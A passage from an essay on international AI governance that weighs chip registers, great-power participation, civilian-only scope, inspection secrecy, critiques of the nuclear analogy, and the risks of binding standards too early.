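It would be easiest to count chips that companies have not made yet. Those already sold are in many countries, and Al Ramiah and colleagues note that companies make millions more every year, most of them easy to move. A register also shows only where a chip is, and devices inside the chip that could report what it is computing need more research. Better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and Belfield accepts that large gains in efficiency would weaken the case for controlling chips.

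### A few powerful states and their secrets

Belfield estimates that only 5 to 10 companies can afford frontier training, so regulators would have few to watch. But most of them are in the United States and China, so an agreement that lacked either country would miss much of the activity it was meant to control. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Switzerland's amendment on nuclear safety had a similar problem.

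Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers agree less about AI than about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. They suggest reserving seats on the organisation's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This might persuade those countries to join, but it would also give them more control over rules that apply to everyone else.

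Trager and colleagues' proposal covers only civilian AI, which leaves another gap. There are precedents for this limit, since the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft and SOLAS excludes warships. Trager and colleagues defend it because arms control is slow and companies do most frontier research. They also hope that armed forces will be pressed to meet civilian standards. But a company can supply the same model to an army and a bank, whereas fighters and airliners are different machines. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include military models in their treaty.

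Governments also fear that inspectors will pass on technical secrets. Under jurisdictional certification, only the national regulator would look inside a company, which reduces that risk but makes it harder for the international body to check what the regulator reports. If a developer found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations would need only 10²⁴ and could fall below a legal threshold. The developer's government might be the only one that knew the threshold was out of date, and it would have a strategic reason not to tell others.

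### Critics of the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and summarises the main criticisms of the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

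Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because we can learn from why a policy that worked for reactors would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to copy the IAEA. The agency's safeguards check one promise by accounting for a few measurable materials, whereas AI rules might have to deal with cyberattacks, discrimination and loss of human control.

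Trager and colleagues also reject the IAEA as their main model, partly because reporting violations to the Security Council is slow and political, as Iran's case has since confirmed.

The early failure of nuclear diplomacy may be more relevant to AI than the later success of inspections. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that governments will reach a comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share a view of what stability would mean.

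### The risk of binding too early

Other critics object to fixing any detailed standard now, and Wasi and colleagues describe two of their arguments. The first is that a standard may be obsolete before most companies adopt it, and may discourage better designs in the meantime. The second is that large companies can afford the lawyers and audits a standard requires, while new competitors may not be able to.

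Wasi and colleagues answer the first argument by proposing standards that specify what a developer must demonstrate but let the developer choose the method. They would revise the core standards every few years and add specialised modules faster. The core could still fall far behind if AI advances at anything like the rate METR reports. A detailed requirement can also exclude good alternatives, as the American double-hull law did.

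On the second argument, they reply that small companies already suffer most from having to satisfy incompatible sets of rules. A single label accepted by every government could save them money. Computing thresholds also exempt most small companies.

The larger risk is that the leading companies will shape the rules. Trager and colleagues note that a few private organisations hold much of the expertise needed to write AI standards, and two of their co-authors worked at Microsoft. They propose seats on the board for civil society and for countries without frontier developers. Those members could question a standard that favoured the largest companies, but would still depend on those companies for much of the technical evidence.
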